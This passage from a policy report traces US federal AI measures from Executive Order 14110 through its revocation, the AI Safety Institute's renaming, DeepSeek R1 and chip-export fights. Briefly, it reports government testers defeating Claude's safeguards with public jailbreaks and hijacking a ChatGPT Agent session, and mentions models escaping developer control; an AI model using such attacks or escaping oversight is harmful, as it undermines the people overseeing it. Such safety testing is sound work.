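| Energy | Plan tools that test models for nuclear, biological and other threats | 270 |
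| Commerce | Report on models whose weights anyone can download | 270 |
| Two senior White House aides | Propose a memorandum on military and intelligence uses | 270 |

The order excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition of an agency and could only encourage them to take part.

Officials worked quickly. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules for the government's own use of AI on 28 March, 150 days after the order was signed. In July the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due so far on time, though this was the administration's own assessment. Completing a task usually meant publishing guidance, a report or a proposal, none of which requires a company to do anything.

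The January survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

Under the proposal, a company that expected to exceed a threshold in the next six months would notify the Bureau by email each quarter. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any partial answer, and seven to respond to follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm this for seven quarters. The Bureau kept the limit of 10²⁶ operations but changed the definition of a cluster to require faster connections. It also dropped the requirement that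 the machines be in one data centre, which would have brought in companies that spread their chips over several sites with fast enough connections.

The law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months and warned clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties. Comments closed on 11 October, and Commerce had issued no final rule when the administration changed 101 days later. In February 2026, a public tracker still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security notice as a proposed rule. The rule on cloud providers was also still a proposal in January 2025, and NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models were a draft.

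Finishing the reporting rule that autumn would have protected it only partly, because the next Congress could still have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce would have had to propose the rule months earlier to avoid that risk. Agencies met most of the order's short deadlines with documents that a new administration could simply withdraw, while the measure with legal force on developers came last.

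### Objections and replies

Republican critics and some industry groups objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. They argued that Congress had written the law to secure supplies in wartime and emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product in peacetime without a vote in Congress.

Commerce replied in the proposed rule that the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models would be available for defence, because makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. Military users also needed models that were reliable and hard to sabotage, which in Commerce's view justified questions about testing and security. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using the same models, so it needed to know what dangerous capabilities developers had found.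 Commerce also noted that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security.

This argument works best for questions about who owns which chips and models, because asking them is close to an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. It is weaker for the results of tests on consumer chatbots, where the main concern was the danger of the product itself. But the Act leaves the president wide discretion over what information is necessary, which would have helped the government in court. No court ruled on the question before the revocation.

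Critics also objected that reporting would slow American companies down. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all large and rich, and that the 10²⁶ limit was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected all respondents together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. On that evidence, the immediate burden was trivial. The objection was stronger for later years, because Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The order allowed for this growth by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but that left companies unsure whether they would have to report in a few years.

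Companies also had reason to worry about security. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. A file describing how each leading developer protects its model weights would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. The Act requires the government to keep such information confidential, but this does not protect it from hackers.

The decisive objection was political. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The second charge concerned the order's provisions on equity and civil rights, which had little to do with biological weapons or the theft of model weights. The subjects did overlap in the order's definition of red-teaming, which included the search for "discriminatory outputs". The administration gave many groups a reason to support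 the order by covering safety, labour, civil rights and immigration in one document, but this also meant that a president who objected to one part could revoke the whole order at once.

Few people doubted that Trump would keep the promise. Before the inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that he had "already vowed to repeal" the order. She added that it was "safe to say that he will not honor the voluntary commitments in full". The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and none had, but the administration that had asked for them was about to leave office.

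### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, 448 days after it was signed. He used Executive Order 14148, published by the White House as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy and contains no argument about AI. Executive Order 14110 is item "ggg" in its list of revoked documents, which is arranged by date. The list contained 78 orders and memoranda, by Trump's own count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Trump was able to revoke the order without responding to anything the Biden administration had learned about AI risk in the previous 15 months.

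Trump gave his reasons for the revocation three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan to carry out that policy.

The revocation immediately ended Biden's instructions to agencies, including those with deadlines still to come. Commerce was no longer under orders to collect reports from developers, and the directive its proposed rule was meant to carry out was gone.

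Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Order 14148 directed White House officials to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Order 14179 required another review, limited to AI. Trump's advisers were to identify actions that might obstruct the new policy, and agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "consistent with applicable law". If that could not be done immediately, agencies were to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. Trump did not cancel OMB's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, but OMB had 60 days to revise them. Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, was included in a separate review of all national security memoranda from his presidency. Each measure therefore needed its own decision, and some survived in altered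 form.

Part of the old order had amended an existing declaration of national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and in March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that this emergency remained in effect. The Defense Production Act was also unchanged. Commerce's power to survey companies under the Act came from a 2012 order by President Obama, which was not on Trump's list. A later administration could use that power to send AI developers another mandatory survey without waiting for Congress.

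## Which US federal measures survived 2025

Of the seven main federal measures of 2023 and 2024, the reporting requirement for developers was the clearest loss after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. It was also the only one that compelled AI companies to do anything. The others applied to the government itself or to researchers it funds, or were voluntary.

| Measure | Legal basis | Fate | Latest position |
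|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended, January 2025 | A June 2026 order invites developers to give the government early access to models, but does not require it |
| US AI Safety Institute | Existing powers of the Commerce Department | Kept, renamed twice | Tests models but has stopped publishing results; a House committee has approved a bill to put it into law |
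| NIST's risk guidance | A 2020 statute for the main framework; the order for its supplement on generative AI | Kept | Voluntary; the administration called for edits in July 2025 |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI (M-24-10) | A 2020 statute and the order | Replaced, April 2025 | M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply its safeguards |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Existing powers of the National Science Foundation; the order set a launch date | Kept | A House committee voted in June 2026 to make it permanent |
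| DNA-synthesis screening | The order, enforced through conditions on federal research money | Replacement ordered, May 2025 | The August 2025 deadline passed without a new version |
| National security memorandum on AI | The president's own authority | Put under review, January 2025 | The White House published a new national security memorandum in June 2026 |

### Rules for agencies and researchers

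OMB's March 2024 memorandum M-24-10 required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly list of its AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to any system that affected people's rights or safety. An agency that could not apply the safeguards to a system by 1 December 2024 generally had to stop using it.

OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept most of its requirements. Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses. They must test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal. OMB dropped the earlier requirements to look for discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human decision. Chief AI officers can still waive the safeguards, as they could under the old rules. Both memoranda cover uses such as benefit claims and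 face recognition, so the surviving safeguards matter much more for civil rights than for catastrophic risk.

NIST's main guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the order. Congress asked for it in 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 as a voluntary method for finding and managing an AI system's risks. Under the order, NIST added a supplement in July 2024 on twelve risks of generative AI, including that it could help people make chemical and biological weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not propose withdrawing it.

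The National AI Research Resource gives academics computing power, data and software that few universities could afford alone. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from technology companies. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

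DNA-synthesis screening fared worse. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which companies that make DNA to order would check both the requested sequences and the customers. Federally funded researchers were supposed to buy only from companies that did these checks, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The administration wanted stricter screening, but its order left laboratories without a settled standard to follow.

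The national security memorandum of October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested. Trump put the memorandum under review, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later gave the same role to the renamed institute, so this part of Biden's policy continued under a different authority. The White House published a new national security memorandum in June 2026. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the institute, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

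### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

Revoking Executive Order 14110 took away many of the US AI Safety Institute's assignments but did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The order, signed two days earlier, does not mention it. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST under existing powers, to do much of the testing work that the order had assigned to the department.

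Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became the institute's director in February 2024. In April, Commerce appointed Paul Christiano, a leading technical alignment researcher, as head of AI safety, and he began designing government tests. He had helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences while at OpenAI. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that year.

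The institute could not compel any company to cooperate, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave it access to their major models before and after release. It worked with its British counterpart to test an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) worked in most cases against the built-in safeguards they tried on the Claude model.

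NIST had also set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measuring AI safety. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, it grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST never shared records of its meetings or achievements. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had done anything. The consortium had survived for more than two years by May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from its name and announced six working groups, including one on chemical and biological security.

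Kelly left in February 2025. The American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris included nobody from the institute. News reports then said that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 recent hires, a serious threat to an office barely a year old. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer, but for several months the institute had no permanent director and no clear instructions.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He told the office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

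Testing of American models continued under the new name. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found a way to take control of a session of its ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the weakness within one business day. No law required the company to allow the testing or to fix what the testers found.

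### Growth and loss of control in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that these and the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to unreleased models from five major developers. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers could also measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part.

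In March, CAISI had also begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It had started a project on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision.

The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April the administration pushed out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce office that oversees the centre, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

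Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in testing. The NSA helps build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers who take part are then asked to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers for money.

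While agencies put the order into effect, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing internally. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by the time of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then refused to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, even though the two had reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit.

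By October the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that Trump had ordered agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, and the new name follows that usage. The administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

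Critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what the British institute receives.

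### Keeping the office without keeping the function

The institute survived 2025 and now has more access to models and does more testing. It had agreements with two developers in 2024 and now tests models from five. But it no longer speaks publicly as it did, so it has lost much of its influence on companies. It cannot block a release, but if it publishes a bad result, customers, journalists and Congress can put pressure on the developer. If the result stays secret, a fix depends on the developer's goodwill or on private pressure from officials.

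The case for some secrecy is reasonable. Detailed findings about weapons could help the wrong people, and developers can train models on widely circulated test questions, which makes the scores meaningless. But a government can publish the results while keeping the questions secret. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. DualChem was the first product of the company's research agreement with the institute, which was announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the questions as realistic, with answers that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

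Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not. Correct answers are only an indirect measure of how much a novice could accomplish in a laboratory, so the scores do not show how dangerous the models are. Still, the project took 20 months and continued through two changes of the office's name, which suggests that technical work on testing can survive considerable political disruption.

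The reporting duty ended, but the government regained some of what it provided through agreements with developers. Testers can now examine models directly, so officials may learn more about dangerous capabilities than they would have from companies' own test results. But the old duty also covered planned training runs and the security of model weights, and developers could not opt out of it. The June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make reviews mandatory, but the NSA would carry them out.

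Obernolte's bill would give CAISSI a statutory basis. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, authorising $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said he might combine it with others for a vote in December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

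### Four explanations of survival

Finished work is safest from revocation when its users don't need officials to keep enforcing it. Companies could use NIST's supplement on generative AI from July 2024 without further help from the government, and the revocation did not change its text. OMB had also finished M-24-10, and agencies were already applying it, but OMB still replaced it. Officials can withdraw even a press release, as when White House officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements, though copies remain on other websites.

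OMB wrote new rules for agencies instead of simply scrapping the old ones partly because a separate law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and keep it up to date. Developers' duty to report ended even though the Defense Production Act, on which it was based, remained in force. A law that only permits officials to act, as that one does, offers little protection once the president no longer wants them to. Even the 2020 act leaves OMB free to choose what its guidance says, which is why the new rules dropped the discrimination checks but kept the testing.

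The institute is the best example of a measure that survived because it was useful to the new administration. Lutnick wanted a single office to deal with AI companies, measure threats to national security and assess foreign models, and the institute already had trained staff and working agreements. Usefulness did not always protect a measure, however. The administration endorsed DNA-synthesis screening in its Action Plan, yet it suspended a working arrangement for screening before it had a replacement.

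Industry support could help explain why the computing pilot survived, since companies had contributed to it and it threatened none of their products. It explains less about what happened to the institute. OpenAI pressed officials to preserve CAISI's role and asked for more funding for it, but the centre still lost control of its publications. Burns lost his job because of his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

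Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as several apply to the same measure. The computing pilot, for example, was already running, had industry support and suited the administration's wish to speed up research. Usefulness to the administration seems to explain why most of the measures survived, but it protects them only weakly, because an administration can change its mind quickly. CAISI announced its largest expansion in May 2026, and within about six weeks officials had told it to stop publishing. A statute would make CAISI much harder to abolish, but a president could still keep its findings secret unless the statute also required it to publish them.

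## DeepSeek and the argument from a race with China

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. Its licence let anyone download, use and modify it freely. A week later Trump cited it as a reason for American companies to compete harder.

### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

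R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers describe how they first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning. They gave an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems whose answers a computer could check, and had it make 16 attempts at each. A program scored every attempt for correctness and for following the required format. The researchers then compared each score with the others for the same problem:

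advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers added example conversations and further rewards to produce R1.

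R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1, but trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 against 75.7. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies did not test under identical conditions.

The cost figure that alarmed investors was already a month old. It came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the model that R1 was built from, and it is a simple multiplication:

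2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The chips were Nvidia H800s, designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American export limits of October 2022. The $2 is an assumed rental price per chip-hour. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the total covered only the final training of V3 and excluded earlier research and test runs. It also excludes the cost of buying the 2,048 chips and paying staff. A later version of the R1 paper put the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate.

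The excluded work can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model, estimates on a similar basis that training the 32-billion-parameter version would cost $2.75 million, assuming a team that already knows the best recipe. The Olmo team ran 1,024 chips for 36 hours just to choose a learning rate for one later stage.

DeepSeek's figure was credible for what it covered. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train partly because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. The rule of thumb used earlier for Order 14110 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the order's general reporting threshold. An American company could have trained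 the same model without telling the government, which is a problem for any law that identifies dangerous models by training compute alone.

### The reaction on 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 per cent on Monday 27 January. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, American companies might be planning to buy too many. Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement".

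Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami the same day. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he first explained that he had revoked Biden's order so that companies could concentrate on "being the best, not just being the most woken", and then turned to China. He called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" but also a positive development, because American companies might now get the same results for less money. He added that nobody knew whether the reported cost was true. The headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) indicates that House Speaker Mike Johnson was harsher about China.

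### The race argument

Race framing is the argument that AI policy should be judged first by whether it helps a country stay ahead of a rival. Applied to American regulation, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain large economic and military advantages.
2. China wants to lead and is close enough to succeed.
3. A Chinese lead would be much worse for the United States and its allies than an American one.
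4. Rules on American developers would slow them down and leave Chinese developers free to catch up.
5. The United States should therefore avoid such rules.

DeepSeek's release was evidence about how close China was. It had no bearing on whether rules slow American companies down, and without that claim the conclusion does not follow. People who accept everything else on the list can replace the claim about rules with a different one and end up supporting a very different policy:

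| Claim about how to stay ahead | Policy it supports |
|---|---|
| Rules slow American developers | Repeal rules and block new ones |
| China's developers are short of advanced chips | Tighten export controls |
| Foreign customers who cannot buy American chips will build on Chinese ones | Export more |
| Rivals could steal or sabotage American models | Require better security and testing |

### What the release can explain

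DeepSeek cannot explain the revocation of Executive Order 14110, because Republicans had already promised it in July 2024. It is also a poor explanation for the order of 23 January that made "global AI dominance" official policy, since Trump signed that order four days before the stock market reacted to DeepSeek.

The idea of a race with China was much older than DeepSeek. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) notes that China's State Council announced in July 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with Biden's advisers and had the impression that the advisers cared most about keeping China from winning. Yet Biden made developers report their training runs and restricted chip exports. Belief in a race is therefore compatible with regulation,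 so the deregulation of 2025 needs some further explanation, such as the new administration's general dislike of rules.

After January, the main change was in how the administration justified the revocation. On the day of the sell-off, Trump was still complaining about "woke" AI, much as the 2024 platform had. By July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) defended the revocation as a way to maintain "global leadership". DeepSeek made that defence easier, because officials could now point to a Chinese model that almost matched an American one.

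The release of R1 probably also influenced some details of the plan, since R1 was the most prominent Chinese open model at the time. In the plan, the White House argued that openly available models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that the leading ones should be founded on American values. It also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A House committee had by then accused DeepSeek of suppressing politically sensitive answers without telling users, according to *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Drafts of the plan would be better evidence of R1's influence than the plan's timing.

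### From company submissions to the Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, ten days after the sell-off, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, and it received more than 10,000. OpenAI named China as a competitor with "strategic advantages", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that national regulation of AI models was critical to national security, according to *White House receives over 10,000 comments on AI development plan*. Amazon argued that open markets best served the country's security. In its roundup, the law and policy site Just Security found that companies, think tanks and civil society groups shared themes including export controls, competition with China and federal preemption of state laws.

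*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats these submissions as proof of how thoroughly industry had adopted the language of national security. They are weaker evidence of what companies believed, because officials had asked for ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and a company that wanted something from them had good reason to answer in the same terms. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka used close reading and software to compare the positions of technology firms, investors, universities and civil society groups. These methods can measure how common an argument is across thousands of pages, but they can't show whether the writers would have made it to a different government.

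The Action Plan appeared in July and opened with the claim that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Under its first part, agencies were to find and remove regulations that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. But its last part contained several measures that people worried about catastrophic risk had wanted. CAISI was to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their customers, and the White House wanted this enforced because it did not trust companies' own attestations. The plan also included investment in research on control and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

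The White House used the race to justify the testing, reasoning that because American models were ahead, adversaries would soon have the same dangerous capabilities. Technical researchers could therefore get support for some of their work from an administration that opposed regulation, if they presented that work as a security matter. The argument is less useful for dangers unrelated to a foreign enemy, such as an American model that escapes its developer's control.

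The plan had no legal force, but three executive orders that accompanied it bound federal agencies, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out. One of the orders promoted exports of American AI technology. Company leaders repeated the plan's language when they praised it. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, welcomed its "clear" mission to "win the AI race" in a statement collected by The American Presidency Project.

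American leaders have continued to use the language of a race. Vice President Vance used it at the Paris summit in February 2025, and in September 2026 Trump told technology executives "you're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser", according to McQue in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

### Chip exports from 2025 to 2026

Republicans who agreed that the United States was in a race with China still disagreed bitterly about chip exports. In his last days in office, Biden had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export limits to countries around the world. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The administration wanted other countries to build on American technology and feared that they would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not get it.

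The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which halted sales. It relented in July, and in August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) links this fee to the more powerful H200, but the August deal concerned the H20.) In December the administration agreed to allow sales of the H200 too. Commerce set conditions in January 2026, including outside review and a limit tied to Nvidia's American sales, and Trump attached a 25 per cent fee. A fee is hard to justify by the race argument, because chips that would strengthen China's military would do so whether or not the government collected a fee.

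Congress, by contrast, had tried to restrict sales of advanced chips to China with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reported. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with White House support. The enacted bill did limit American investment in Chinese AI, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

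The next dispute began in January 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress review and block certain chip sales, as it can with major arms deals. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks endorsed a post against it. Mast replied that the critics were repeating Nvidia's talking points "to sell chips to China". Each side accused the other of helping Beijing, and appeals to the race with China could not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about the effects of chip sales.

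A scandal broke the deadlock in Congress. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, a claim Beijing rejects. Sponsors of three bills, from both parties, quickly demanded that the next defence bill include them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version already contained all three, so this policy window, unlike that of 2023, opened with finished proposals.

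According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the leaders of both houses and the relevant committees had approved including the bills in the defence bill by 4 December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres, a provision the White House had helped to add. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by allied countries. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

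Opponents of the bills also appeal to the race with China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising that fact. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

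The precedent is serious, but looser licensing has not clearly won customers back. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

If the three bills become law, Congress will have placed binding rules on AI hardware before placing any on the developers of frontier models. How tractable a measure is therefore depends heavily on whom it restricts. Export limits could slow Chinese developers, but they would not make American models safer. Chip tracking may have a wider use, since governments that agreed to limit training would need to know where the chips were.

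### Objections to the framing, and talks with Beijing

Some critics deny that the two countries are in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage that calls the idea largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and argues that the real race is among American companies. China's 2017 goal partly answers this, although a government can want to lead an industry without trying to be first to build AI that surpasses humans. A better reply is that if Chinese models could help an army or a hacker, American officials would have to prepare for them whatever Beijing intended.

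Others accept that the competition is real but worry about its effects. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned years before DeepSeek that a race, or even talk of one, makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely. Defenders of the race framing answer that restraint by one country achieves little if the other carries on. That is a reason to seek limits that bind both countries, and a reason to have no limits only if agreement is impossible.

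The two governments took a small step in that direction in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what companies in either country may build. But governments that see each other as rivals can still share an interest in avoiding accidents, and Trump agreed to the talks in the same month he spoke of winners and losers.

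Companies may also be using the race to get what they want anyway. Developers have cited China in asking for relief from state laws, and Nvidia's allies have cited it in asking for permission to sell to China. A self-interested argument can still be correct, so the claim that rules would make the United States lose its lead has to be tested directly. DeepSeek's success does little to support that claim, because the American developers it nearly caught up with were working under almost no federal restrictions. When R1 came out, no federal rule had stopped an American company from training or releasing a model, and even the reporting system that Commerce had proposed would have taken companies little time.

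## How the summits and safety institutes changed their agenda

Governments' common agenda on AI changed almost as much as Washington's, even though no American president could revoke what other governments had agreed. In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, at the fourth meeting in the series, they endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk".

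### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Official title | Host's emphasis | Endorsed by | Main promise about frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Shared research on the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
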